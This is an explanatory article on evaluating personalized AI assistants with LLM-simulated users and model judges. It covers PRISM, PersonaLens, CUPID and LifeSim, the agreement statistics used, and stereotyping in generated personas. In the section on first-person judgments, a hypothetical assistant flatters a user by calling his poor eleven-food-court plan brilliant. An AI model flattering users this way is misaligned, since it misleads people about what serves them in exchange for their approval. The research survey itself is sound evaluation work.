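# Simulated Users as Judges of Personalized AI Assistants

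## Personalized assistants and why they are tested on simulated people

A personalized assistant is an AI assistant that adapts its answers to what it knows about a particular user. Its developers need to know whether this helps, but the user often isn't available to ask. A common substitute is a simulated user, which is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) told to act as a person based on a description called a persona. The persona may include demographics, stated values or past messages. The simulated user talks to the assistant, rates its answers, or does both, and the developer treats the ratings as predictions of what the real person would have thought.

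### What a personalized assistant does

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) defines personalization as tailoring a model's output to an individual user's preferences, needs and behavior. Shops and streaming services have long personalized their recommendations, and AI assistants personalize their responses using stored information about the user. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Its first memory feature, from April 2024, mostly saved facts that users told it to remember, while the version announced in OpenAI's *Dreaming* in June 2026 draws on past conversations without being asked. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an assistant that can look through Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user allows it, and Kumari's *AI memory explained* reports similar plans at Apple and Meta.

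OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a user who will be in Singapore for work in July, has a few days free at the end, and asks for a plan. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the usual sights: the Marina Bay waterfront, Chinatown, food courts, perhaps cocktails. With memory, it can take into account that the user photographs wildlife, wants a hotel with strong air conditioning, and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. The second plan sets aside a full day for the bird park and the night safari, with indoor breaks during the midday heat.

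Call this traveler Ana, and suppose that a second traveler, Ben, types the same request. Ben travels to eat, likes noise and crowds, and doesn't own a camera. Ana's plan would bore him, and the generic one may suit him fairly well. Both plans can list every opening hour correctly and still differ in how well they suit him.

### Why there is no answer key

Developers test much of what language models do against a fixed standard, such as the correct result of a sum or a set of tests for code. For longer text, they have often used scores such as BLEU, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. These scores are unreliable even without personalization. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (Richards and Wessel, 2025) shows a wrong answer scoring high because it reuses the reference's wording, and a correct one scoring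 low because it does not. Personalization adds the problem that a perfect reference for Ana is a bad one for Ben. Giving each person their own reference does not solve this, because the same person could write a good answer in several ways. *Panza* (2024), which describes a program that drafts emails in its owner's style, points out that there is no one correct way to write a given email, even for its own author.

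Some parts of personalization can be checked against an answer key. If Ana is vegetarian, a checker can see whether the dinner suggestions contain meat, and OpenAI tests its memory system on cases like this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's own figures, in which the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% with the 2024 system to 71.3% with the 2026 one. This is a large gain in applying known preferences, but it doesn't show whether Ana would have liked the plan, which depends on how the assistant balanced birds, heat and walking distance, and on much that she never told it.

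*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on coding problems, using model judges to choose the better answer from the viewpoint of four kinds of programmer. On the same unaltered problems, one model in a pair won 3% of the comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced programmer. No actual beginners took part in these comparisons, so the numbers measure how strongly the judges reacted to the profile. Still, they show that asking which model is better can be meaningless without specifying the user. In the paper's survey of 51 mostly technical AI users, 92% judged answers by correctness, but 41% also considered fit with their own way of working, which an answer key shared by all users cannot capture.

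### Who can judge a personalized answer

The natural judge of a personalized assistant is its user. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (2025), a survey of the field, holds that only the target user can accurately tell whether a text fits their preferences and needs. In *ExPerT*, Salemi, Killingback and Zamani (2025) make much the same claim about the person who wrote the prompt.

A first-person judgment is a rating by the person the answer was personalized for, so nobody has to guess what that person wanted. *ExPerT* (2026), a different project from Salemi's of the same name, collected such judgments. Its system guesses a user's expertise from the wording of a question and from typing behavior, and adapts the answer to it. The researchers went back to participants from their original study, paid them 15 dollars, and showed each of them three answers per question: one written without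 regard to expertise, one based on the expertise the participant had reported, and one based on the system's guess. The participants were more satisfied with both adapted versions than with the unadapted one.

First-person judgments are limited too, because they record what people like, not necessarily what serves them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement, unwarranted flattery and avoidance of disagreement. If Ben proposes to visit eleven food courts in one afternoon and the assistant calls it a brilliant plan, Ben may give the answer full marks. He is the authority on whether the answer pleased him, but in this case he is a poor judge of whether it served him.

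In a third-person judgment, somebody else reads about Ana and works out what she would prefer. Most human checks in this field are of this kind, and there is reason to be wary of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had marked the emotions they expressed in them. Six strangers per post and five language models then marked the same posts. Their agreement with the writers was low to fair, with Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement; the measure is explained below). Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did somewhat better than other strangers, and the models did better than the strangers on most emotions. Emotions in a post differ from preferences between two travel plans, but both are private states that an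 outsider has to infer from text.

Simulated judgments are third-person judgments, even when a simulated Ana writes "I prefer the second plan", because the model inferred that preference from a description. The same is true of a persona-conditioned judge, a language model asked directly which answer a person with a given persona would prefer.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its model judge agreed with the human majority in 90.14% of cases. The humans were nine graduate students in computer science, who read a profile and chose the answer that looked more personalized and useful for that person. The figure therefore measures how often the model and the students made the same guess about someone else's preference. The people behind the profiles may have chosen differently.

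Outsiders also do not always agree on what a user would prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid annotators chose which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, or rated them "about the same". They agreed with one another in 47.4% of ratings and with two model judges in 59.0% on average. Some of the disagreement came from ties, which the annotators chose in 22% of ratings and the models almost never chose. With ties left out, the annotators' agreement with one another rose to 65.1%, which is still a loose standard for judging a simulator.

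### Why developers simulate users anyway

If users are the best judges of their own assistants, the best test is to ask them, but Richards and Wessel note that user studies are expensive, slow and do not scale. Scale matters most during development. Small changes in the wording of an assistant's instructions can alter its behavior, so developers want to retest after every change, perhaps dozens of times a week. Volunteers would not tolerate that many tests, but simulated users are available at any hour for the price of the computation. Richards and Wessel recommend simulation as a complement to user studies, not a replacement.

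Repeating a test is also hard because researners need the same people again to compare this year's assistant with last year's on first-person judgments. Salemi and colleagues call that infeasible across studies. The PRISM-X experiment did bring back 530 participants from a 2023 study in 2025, but few projects can manage that. With simulated users, any laboratory can rerun the comparison using the same file of personas.

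Privacy is another reason to test on invented personas, who have no private data to protect. The more an assistant knows about someone, the less that person will want strangers to read the material needed to judge it. The users who tested Panza rated drafts of their own emails, and for privacy reasons the developers released neither the prompts nor the drafts, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

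These reasons have led many researchers to test personalization without real users. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, searched the 2025 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, for papers with "personalized" or "personalization" in the title. They found 43 and kept the 31 that introduced a new method or evaluation. According to their introduction, 18 of the 31 used synthetic user data, 17 used language models as judges, and two ran studies with real end users, one with eight users and the other with 1,233. Their appendix instead counts 14 papers that relied mainly on synthetic data and 18 with model judges, but lists the same two with real users. Only ten of the papers with model judges had checked whether the judge was reliable.

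A search by title at one conference will miss some work, and a single author did the labeling, but two out of 31 is still a clear minority. Many of the remaining papers compare a model's output with something a real user once wrote. Balepur and colleagues object that this assumes a model can never write anything the user would like better. Their interviews with 21 researchers who used a personalized research tool found faults that their model judges had missed.

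### The PRISM dataset

Testing how good a simulated user is requires data from people who have both described themselves and judged actual answers. Several later tests rely on the PRISM dataset (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in November and December 2023 from 1,500 people across 75 countries.

Each participant first filled in a survey that asked for demographics, a short text about their values, and another about how an AI model should behave. They also used sliders to show how much they cared about qualities such as factuality or creativity. Then they talked to language models, ideally six times: twice about anything, twice about something that mattered to their values, and twice about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible"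 to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it, and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 ratings, each linked to the profile of the person who gave it. A researcher can therefore give a simulator the profile, hide the ratings, and check how many it predicts correctly.

Any test built on PRISM inherits its limitations. The sample leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it took part in English. The models were instructed to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, much shorter than a three-day plan for Singapore would be. None of the models was personalized, so the ratings show only which ordinary answers each person liked. The survey asked participants which qualities they valued, and their replies correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a particular answer.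 Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may account for this, but the finding is still a concern for anyone who builds personas from stated values.

Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying the whole group cost about £15,750, before any other expenses. That is a lot of money for a doctoral student, though not for a company.

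### How to read the numbers

The simplest measure is the percentage of agreement. If Ana picks one plan from each of ten pairs and her simulated counterpart makes the same pick in seven, agreement is 70%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. If "tie" is a third option, random guessing gets only 33%, so a score of 55% is weak with two options but respectable with three.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For Ana's ten pairs, that gives (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each side gives each verdict, so agreement can be high while kappa is low. If Ana prefers the shorter plan in nine pairs out of ten, a judge that always picks the shorter plan, without reading either, agrees with her 90% of the time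 but has a kappa of 0. The 90.14% agreement with the graduate students corresponds to a kappa of 0.80, because the agreement expected by chance there was only about 50%.

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For scores, researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only their order. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) uses both in one human check, with kappa for pass-or-fail items and Spearman's correlation for scores from 1 to 5. If Ana gives four plans 20, 40, 60 and 90 points and the simulator gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 despite the different scales. If the simulator swaps the top two, the correlation falls to 0.8. A value of 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

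Kendall's tau also compares two rankings, by counting how many pairs they put in the same order and how many they reverse. Four assistants form six pairs. Ana ranks them A, B, C, D and the simulator ranks them A, B, D, C, so five pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, which gives a tau of (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Random rankings have an average tau of 0. Swapping two neighbors lowers tau more than it lowers Spearman's correlation, so a tau from one paper can't be compared directly with a Spearman correlation from another.

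The odds ratio measures how much a feature shifts a choice. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If people choose a plan 50% of the time when it is short and 60% of the time when it is long, the odds are 1 and 1.5, and the odds ratio for length is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that length makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it makes people less likely to choose the plan. An odds ratio tends to make an effect sound bigger than it is. In this example, people choose the long plan only 1.2 times as often as the short one.

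## How a test with simulated users runs, step by step

To test whether an assistant suits Ana without asking her, a developer writes a persona describing her and a task, in this case getting a plan for her free days in Singapore. The simulated Ana receives both and writes an opening message. The assistant replies, and the two continue until she has her plan or the conversation reaches a maximum length. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the conversation. The developer repeats this with other personas and tasks and ranks the assistants by their average scores.

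The outcome depends heavily on what information each model is given. The model playing Ana must be told that she photographs wildlife, or it cannot react as she would. The judge needs the same fact to assess whether the plan suits her. The assistant usually starts without it, because the test measures whether the assistant can find it out or recall it from earlier conversations.

### What the simulated user gives away

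If the simulated Ana opens with "I photograph wildlife, I hate crowds and I need strong air conditioning", the assistant only has to repeat her words back. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for long-term assistants, limits the information its simulated user is given, because a leaked preference makes the task easier and the score less meaningful. The simulator in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is given the preferences, but may show them only through what it asks for, accepts, rejects or corrects. It may not name them or use phrases such as "as usual" that point to an earlier session. Fixed rules and a second model check its messages during the run, and a later audit of all the messages found no leaks.

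*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a stricter scheme. The simulated user reveals a hidden fact only when the assistant's question matches it, and otherwise gives a stock answer such as "I haven't decided yet". This prevents the leak, but real people often volunteer information. A test with such a user probably favors assistants that ask many questions.

A simulated user's responses can also be changed by facts that the person it represents could not know. For example, a model playing a first-time visitor to Singapore was trained on more text about the city than most residents have read. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) calls this knowledge leakage and warns that it could make simulated users unnaturally cooperative and assistants look better than they are. In 96 questions, personas told they had never heard of an obscure real item, such as psyllium husk, never claimed to know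 it. But it's easier to deny knowing something than to rate an answer as if one didn't know it.

### A user agent and a judge with the same profile

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to play the user and another to judge. Its 1,500 profiles take their demographics from participants in PRISM. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, generated the rest: preferences in up to 20 areas, such as films, flights and restaurants, and a summary for each area of the user's invented past conversations with an assistant. In one profile, the demographics describe a Canadian man between 35 and 44 who works full-time and has never married, and the model added that he likes Christopher Nolan and Quentin Tarantino and prefers a reclining seat.

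Most of the 111 tasks concern a single area, but 25 combine several, such as a film, a dinner and a sports broadcast in one weekend. Claude 3 Sonnet also plays the user. It receives the whole profile, the task, and a situation with details such as the time of day and the device. It is instructed to write one to three sentences at a time, to avoid listing preferences in the first message, and to add a stop word once the task is complete and the user is satisfied. In the standard setup, the assistant receives the conversation so far and a general instruction to personalize, but not the profile. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives the profile, situation, task and conversation.

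The judge marks whether the assistant completed the task, rates how natural and coherent the conversation was, and scores personalization from 1 to 4. An assistant gets a 1 if it ignores or contradicts known preferences, or asks for basic information it should already have. It gets a 2 if it respects preferences only when the user states them in the current conversation. It gets a 3 if it applies preferences from past conversations without a reminder, and a 4 if it anticipates needs from the user's habits.

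On tasks in a single area, the seven assistants averaged between 1.93 (Mistral 7B) and 2.32 (Claude 3.5 Haiku). Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that personalization has much room to improve. But part of the shortfall comes from the setup. An assistant that has never seen the past conversations can hardly earn a 3 for applying them, and it risks a 1 if it asks. When the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet summaries of those conversations, its score rose from 2.13 to 2.59, a gain larger than the gap between the best and worst assistants in the standard setup. Before treating the ranking as a measure of skill, a developer should check what information each assistant had access to.

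Claude 3 Sonnet might have had an advantage, since it wrote the profiles and played the user as well as being one of the assistants tested. It came fifth of seven on personalization, so there is no sign of a large advantage. The shared profile is a more serious problem. Suppose Ana's profile wrongly says that she wants quiet dinners. The simulated Ana asks for a quiet restaurant and the assistant finds one. The judge gives a high score because all of this agrees with the profile, and no step in the test could reveal the mistake.

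To check the judge, three researchers with experience in personalization scored 100 of the conversations using the same guide as the judge. Of the six qualities compared, the judge agreed least with the researchers on personalization, which is the quality the benchmark is meant to measure. Cohen's kappa between the judge and each researcher averaged 0.52 for personalization and 0.78 for task completion. The researchers agreed more closely with one another on personalization, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.75.

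### Hinting until the assistant gets it right

Unlike the preferences in PersonaLens, which stay the same across situations, those in *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) depend on the circumstances. For example, a scientist might favor classical methods in papers with one colleague and computational methods in papers with another. Kim, Lee and colleagues had a model write 252 personas, each with eight such circumstances and a preference for each circumstance. One persona is an accountant who has taken up astronomy. When she asks about her telescope, she wants explicit warnings about what not to do and an explanation of what could go wrong.

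GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits each preference into a checklist, with about three items on average. It then plays the user in a series of past conversations, with the persona, the preference and the checklist in its instructions. The assistant in these conversations is a small Llama model that sees only the messages and an instruction to be brief. After each reply, the simulated user goes through the checklist, gives a score from 1 to 10, and picks some of the items to hint at. If a reply about aligning the telescope has no warnings, it might get a 3, and the astronomer might answer that she is afraid of breaking something. If the next reply gives warnings but doesn't mention consequences, the score goes up and the next hint concerns the consequences. When the score reaches 10, she writes a last, satisfied message and stops. Kim and colleagues chose a weak assistant because its failures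 draw out more hints.

These scores only steer the conversations that later serve as the user's history. The models under test receive eight past conversations and a new request that mentions the telescope but not the preference. They have to state the preference and, in a separate task, write a reply that satisfies it. GPT-4o, now the judge, uses the true preference and the checklist to grade the reply from 1 to 10.

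DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the replies, at 7.68, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 4.76. All ten models improved when told the preference directly, scoring between 7.36 and 9.72. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 4.93 to 8.84. Most of the models could therefore write a suitable reply but had failed to work out what the user wanted. This diagnosis is useful and holds even though the astronomer is simulated.

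The conversations are tidier than real ones. Every item on the checklist is supposed to come up at least once, and the simulated user keeps going until the reply is perfect, while a real user might accept an adequate reply or leave. CUPID measures how well a model identifies a preference that was deliberately included in the record, but real records may not contain the preference at all.

Giving the judge the checklist makes grading more consistent, but it also limits the grade to what the checklist covers. A reply with a warning in every line could get full marks even if a real person in the astronomer's place would give up halfway through. The same checklist also guided the simulated user's hints, so an assistant that does well has reconstructed the list, and anything else a person might have liked or disliked barely counts.

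### Users with a past and a daily routine

In *LifeSim*, Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) tried to give simulated users a reason for asking for help. They used the belief-desire-intention model, an account of practical reasoning that goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. A user's beliefs are their profile plus an understanding of the current situation. Their desires are things they might want help with at that moment, and their intention is the one they act on.

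The program first assigns each user a real route through New York or Tokyo, taken from people's check-ins on the app Foursquare, and adds the weather. At some of the stops, a model guesses what might be happening to the user, then retrieves nine possible requests from more than 113,000 pairs of events and requests, built from real people's questions to chatbots. A model removes the impossible requests and ranks the rest by likelihood. The program then draws one at random, with the chance of the request at rank r proportional to e^(−r). If all nine remain, the first has a chance of 63%, the second 23% and the third 9%, so the user tends to do the likely thing but not always. Another model adapts the event to the place, the weather and the user's profile, and the program adds it to the user's history. With 120 users and ten events each, this gives 1,200 scenarios.

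Each scenario has a checklist of up to five intentions, some explicit and some implicit. In one, a man at the gym asked how to burn fat. He wanted something low-impact, such as swimming, but didn't say so at first. The assistant recommended strength training and intervals, never asked what he liked, and kept to general advice even after he had ruled out running. The model playing the user (Qwen3-32B in the main experiments) receives both kinds of intention, reveals them gradually, and shows mild displeasure when the assistant misses an implicit one. The assistant receives the scene and a predicted profile. Three judge models mark each item on the checklist as fulfilled or not. On average, they marked GPT-5 as fulfilling 76.9% of the explicit intentions and 48.9% of the implicit ones.

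In a longer version of the test, the user reveals preferences in the first conversation and the assistant has to apply them in the last. As the history grew, scores for implicit intentions fell while scores for explicit ones held steady. A single conversation or a fixed set of transcripts would not have shown this difference.

LifeSim also uses the same models in more than one role. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the scenarios and drafted the checklist items, and human experts selected which items to use. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored highest on fulfilling implicit intentions, with 58.2% and 50.8%. They may be better at guessing what people need or what a DeepSeek model would put on a checklist, and the scores don't show which. All three judges were also among the assistants they scored. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of each judge's individual biases, but it doesn't remove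 a bias that all three share.

A longer simulation can also go wrong in more places. One published example pairs the profile of an anxious, solitary young woman with a series of events about a middle-aged married man who is building muscle. This is a single example and may just be a mistake in assembling the table. GPT-4o rated the fit between events and profiles at 97 out of 100 on average, but an average that high doesn't rule out mismatches like this one.

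### Reading a conversation or holding it

So far, the simulated user has held the conversations itself, which is called live simulation. In transcript judging, a cheaper alternative, it only reads and rates finished conversations. Kirk and colleagues ran both in their PRISM-X experiment, giving GPT-4o the profile of a real participant each time. For transcript judging, GPT-4o also received that participant's conversations with four different assistants and ranked them. For live simulation, besides the profile, it received only the instruction the participant had been given, for example to discuss something controversial. It then held its own conversations with the four assistants and ranked them.

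Kirk and colleagues call transcript judging the easier task, because the simulator gets to "peek" at what the human wrote. If Ben answers one assistant with "shorter, please" and another with "great, and where do I get dessert?", the simulator can guess his ranking without knowing anything else about him. It may then agree with Ben because of his messages and not because of the persona. A developer who changes the assistant also needs new conversations, because Ben's messages are replies to the assistants he talked to, and nobody knows what he would have written to a new one.

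Live simulation can supply them, but the simulated Ben may pick another topic, write more clearly than Ben does, or accept a plan that Ben would have argued with. If the final ranking differs from Ben's, the developer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the simulator talked differently from Ben or judged differently. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests the two separately. It tests how the simulator talks by having GPT-4o compare a real conversation with a simulated one and try to pick out the real user. The ideal accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The paper tests the simulator's judgment by comparing ratings of the assistants in simulated conversations with the ratings that humans gave after their own conversations.

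### One model or two

In PRISM-X, the model that plays the user in the conversation also does the ranking. *PersonaEval* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses one model for both conversation and judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 receives a persona, chooses a goal that suits it, talks to a chatbot for up to eight turns, and then fills in a rating form in character. One persona was a nail artist who wanted non-toxic polish in deep jewel tones. The chatbot offered removers and top coats, and the simulated artist rated it 2 out of 7.

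An advantage of this design is that the rating comes from the same point of view as the conversation, but this also means the two are not independent. If the model misreads Ana as fussy, it will make her fussy both in the conversation and on the form, and the rating will seem to confirm the conversation. The model can also see what it wrote as Ana when it chooses a number, so a line like "thanks, that's perfect" can influence the rating.

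Traits that should affect only a simulated user's behavior can also affect its judgment. Kim and Park (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, studied simulated users of recommendation systems whose personas included their tastes and how long they tend to browse. Simulated users with a stronger browsing trait interacted with items that did not match their tastes, and their satisfaction scores rose with the number of pages they viewed. The average score therefore depends partly on how many keen browsers the developer included.

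The length limit can also affect ratings. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 92% of the conversations with a financial chatbot reached the eight-turn limit, while none of the conversations with a medical chatbot did. One simulated accounting clerk rated the financial chatbot 4 out of 7 because it kept asking for assumptions and never produced the calculation. A few more turns might have changed that rating.

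A separate judge, as in PersonaLens, has no earlier statements of its own to stay consistent with, and a developer can replace it without changing the simulated user. But it has only the information the developer gives it. It needs the user's profile to grade much more than general quality, and it then grades how well the answer matches that profile, so any mistake in the profile carries over into the grade.

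### Fidelity to a profile and fidelity to a person

All of these benchmarks used human checkers, but only for a limited set of questions. The three researchers who tested the PersonaLens judge read the invented profile and applied the written guide. For CUPID, paid online workers checked whether the user's messages expressed each item on the checklist, and rated how realistic the new requests were (4.08 out of 5 on average). The researchers then corrected about 9% of the cases. For LifeSim, three master's students rated whether the simulated user's messages fitted the intention, the profile and the situation, and whether they sounded natural. Liu and colleagues scored whether each interaction was consistent with its persona, and left comparison with real users to future work.

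The person described in a profile did not judge the answers in any of these four projects. In CUPID this would be impossible, because the personas are invented. PersonaLens uses the demographics of real PRISM participants, so the Canadian in the example presumably exists, but he was not asked about Tarantino.

The checkers established that the simulated user or the judge acts in line with the written profile. A developer who wants to know what Ana would think needs the simulated verdict to match hers. Following the profile can provide that match only if the profile is true of her and contains enough information to settle the question.

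The second condition can fail even when the profile is entirely true. Suppose 100 travelers have profiles identical to Ana's, and 60 of them prefer the plan with the bird park while 40 prefer another plan. A simulator receives the same text for all 100, so the best it can do is choose the bird park every time and be wrong about 40 people. A checker who compares its choices with the profile would find no errors. The profile lacks the information that distinguishes the two groups, a gap known as persona sparsity.

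Even ratings of how closely a simulated user follows its profile can depend on who gives them. When Duan and colleagues removed the part of their simulated user that keeps track of earlier answers, the model judges' rating of its consistency with the profile fell from 96.0 to 86.0, while the students' rating fell only from 95.3 to 94.4. The comparison is rough because the students saw only 30 scenarios.

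Sounding human doesn't show that a simulated user matches a particular person either. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports a blind test with 64 transcripts in which people correctly told real users from simulated ones 51.6% of the time. They judged 72% of the full system's transcripts to be human, compared with 75% of the real ones. But even a perfectly lifelike imitation of Ben would be a bad guide to Ana. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) comes closer, because it compares a simulated user's messages with those of the real user it imitates. A model scores the resemblance from 1 to 10, based on things like typos, slang and the number of turns. This comparison covers how the person writes, but not which answer the person prefers.

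Some tests don't need real people. *MemAudit* (2026) gives each simulated user 31 hidden facts and checks whether an assistant can recover them from conversations about other things. It states that these facts carry "no psychometric claim". Invented users are better than real ones for this purpose because the developer knows the right answers in advance. They are better for the same reason when testing whether models can infer preferences, as in CUPID, which found that models fail to infer preferences they could easily satisfy. But only real users can confirm that they will be happier with an assistant that scores 2.32 than with one that scores 2.13.

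## Where personas come from and how stereotyped they are

A simulated user starts from a written description of a person. The parts of that description that aren't drawn from a real person come from a language model's assumptions about what such people are like, and those assumptions can distort a test before the first message.

### Four sources of a persona

Personas are furthest from any real person when a model invents everything about them, as with the accountant and her telescope in CUPID. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analyzed 83 prompts that researchers used to generate personas with models. The researchers asked for the traditional details of demographics, behavior and attitudes, and often wanted the text to be short. Short personas are convenient, but the model playing the user has to guess whatever they leave out.

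A second method takes the demographics from census tables and lets a model add the rest. The tables have to show how attributes combine. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) warns that drawing each attribute separately can produce a person who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. With the right tables, a developer gets a realistic number of 70-year-old women in Florida. The census doesn't record what those women like to do on holiday, so the model still has to make that up. PersonaLens similarly takes demographics from real PRISM participants and tastes from Claude.

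Personas can also be built from what real people post on social media. For *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) collected public posts from Bluesky, kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, and sampled about 3,000 of them. They removed names, links and other identifiers, then used Google's Gemma 3 27B to turn each user's posts into a first-person life story. To measure how much the model had made up, they split 250 of the stories into individual claims and checked whether the posts supported each one. The posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had fewer than 20 posts to work from, and 75% when it had more than 200.

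A model judge found contradictions in 18% of the stories, compared with 63% of life stories that a model made up without any posts and 4% of personas written by people. These figures are approximate, since the judge agreed with human annotators only 69% of the time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend their personas for simulating populations and say that they do not faithfully reconstruct any one individual. The personas therefore cannot stand in for a particular user, which is what a personalized assistant would most need them to do.

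Personas are closest to real people when they are based on a person's own answers to a survey or an interview. The simulated users in PRISM-X have such personas, so researchers can also ask the real people for their verdicts. These personas are expensive to collect, and even accurate ones can lack information about the person's preferences for hotels or dinner. The model then fills in the missing details during the conversation, so an accurate persona reduces invention but doesn't eliminate it.

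### Three ways to misrepresent a person

A simulated user might have the persona of a 70-year-old woman travelling to Singapore. Making her afraid of smartphones only because of her age would be a stereotype, since the trait is inferred from her membership of a group. If she really is a keen gardener but brings up her roses even when she asks about air conditioning, she is a caricature, because what she says exaggerates one of her traits. Flattening means that simulated members of a group differ too little from one another, so it only becomes visible with many simulated users. For example, a hundred simulated women of 70 might all choose the botanic garden and an early dinner, while a hundred real ones would make more varied choices.

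These faults can occur separately, so a developer needs a separate test for each. The gardener is a caricature even though her profile is accurate, and a hundred simulated users can be too alike without matching any stereotype of their group.

### Measuring stereotypes

One way to find a model's stereotypes is to give it facts that reveal little about a person's group and see which group it picks. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed copies of a personality questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions. For each copy, they asked the models to describe a person who might have given those answers, including the person's gender, race, religion, politics and sexual orientation.

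Four of the five models made between 89% and 100% of these personas white, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 62% white and 35% Asian. No model produced any Muslim or Jewish personas. The gender split varied widely between models. From the same questionnaires, GPT-3.5 produced 91% women and Llama 3.2 3B produced only men. A developer who switches models may therefore get a very different test population from the same instructions.

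The researchers then changed the answers to give every questionnaire the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behavior. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to non-binary identities, and they worry that the models treat these identities as pathological. Not all models show this stereotype, since the share stayed below 1% with GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models.

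The 826 questionnaires had been filled in by GPT-4o rather than people, so the experiment shows what models associate with a personality, but not how often they would be wrong about a real respondent. It also shows that comparing questionnaire scores can easily miss a demographic skew. When GPT-4o's personas took the questionnaire again, their average scores were within 0.1 points of the originals on all four scales, which run from 0 to 6, even though 99% of the personas were white.

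Researchers can also measure stereotyping by asking people to rate personas. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) had ten people with a background in human-computer interaction write one persona each, and had GPT-4o write ten more under the same headings. Then 54 lay participants rated all 20 on scales from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written which. They could tell the two kinds apart to some degree, with a medium effect size of about 0.4. They rated the model's personas as more stereotypical (effect size 0.31), more positive and more consistent (about 0.6 each for the last two).

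The ten personas GPT-4o wrote were all between 27 and 50 and had office jobs in technology, business or management. One of them, a digital marketer, relaxes by reading about trends in digital marketing. The personas written by people included a firefighter, a gardener, several retirees and a ten-year-old boy who loves birds. They also included a 72-year-old former secretary who lets her husband handle every device in the house, so human-written personas can be stereotyped too. GPT-4o was prompted for ten user personas with no mention of variety, and a more careful prompt might have produced a more varied group.

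The participants found both kinds of persona equally believable, so a developer who asked reviewers only whether a persona seemed like a real person would have missed the difference in stereotyping.

### Measuring caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed a measure of caricature that does not depend on human impressions. They distrusted such impressions partly because people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Their method compares three sets of texts by the same model. In one test, GPT-4 writes 100 forum comments about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, 100 on the same topic as simply "a person", and 100 as a nonbinary person with no topic given.

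The first step is to train a small classifier to distinguish the nonbinary person's comments on electronics from those of "a person". If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no recognizable difference, so there is nothing to exaggerate. Cheng and colleagues call this part individuation. People from different groups may well have different things to say about a topic, so a recognizable difference is not a fault in itself.

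The second step measures exaggeration. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers find the words typical of the persona without a topic and those typical of the topic without a persona, and draw an axis between the two. They then calculate how far each set of texts leans toward the persona's end. If *s* is the average for the persona's comments on the topic, *t* the average for the comments by "a person", and *p* the average for the persona without a topic, the score is

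(*s* − *t*) / (*p* − *t*).

Suppose *t* is 0.1, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4. The score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, so comments meant to be about electronics have moved three quarters of the way toward talk about being nonbinary. A score of 0 would mean they lean no further toward the persona than anyone's comments on electronics do.

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, each described only by a label such as "a woman" or "a conservative", on topics from health to abortion. The program in the first step could distinguish every persona from "a person" better than chance. In the forum comments, exaggeration was strongest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and weakest for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than narrow ones such as how to overcome a fear of driving. A request to plan three free days in Singapore is fairly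 narrow, so it may produce less caricature than an invitation to chat about travel.

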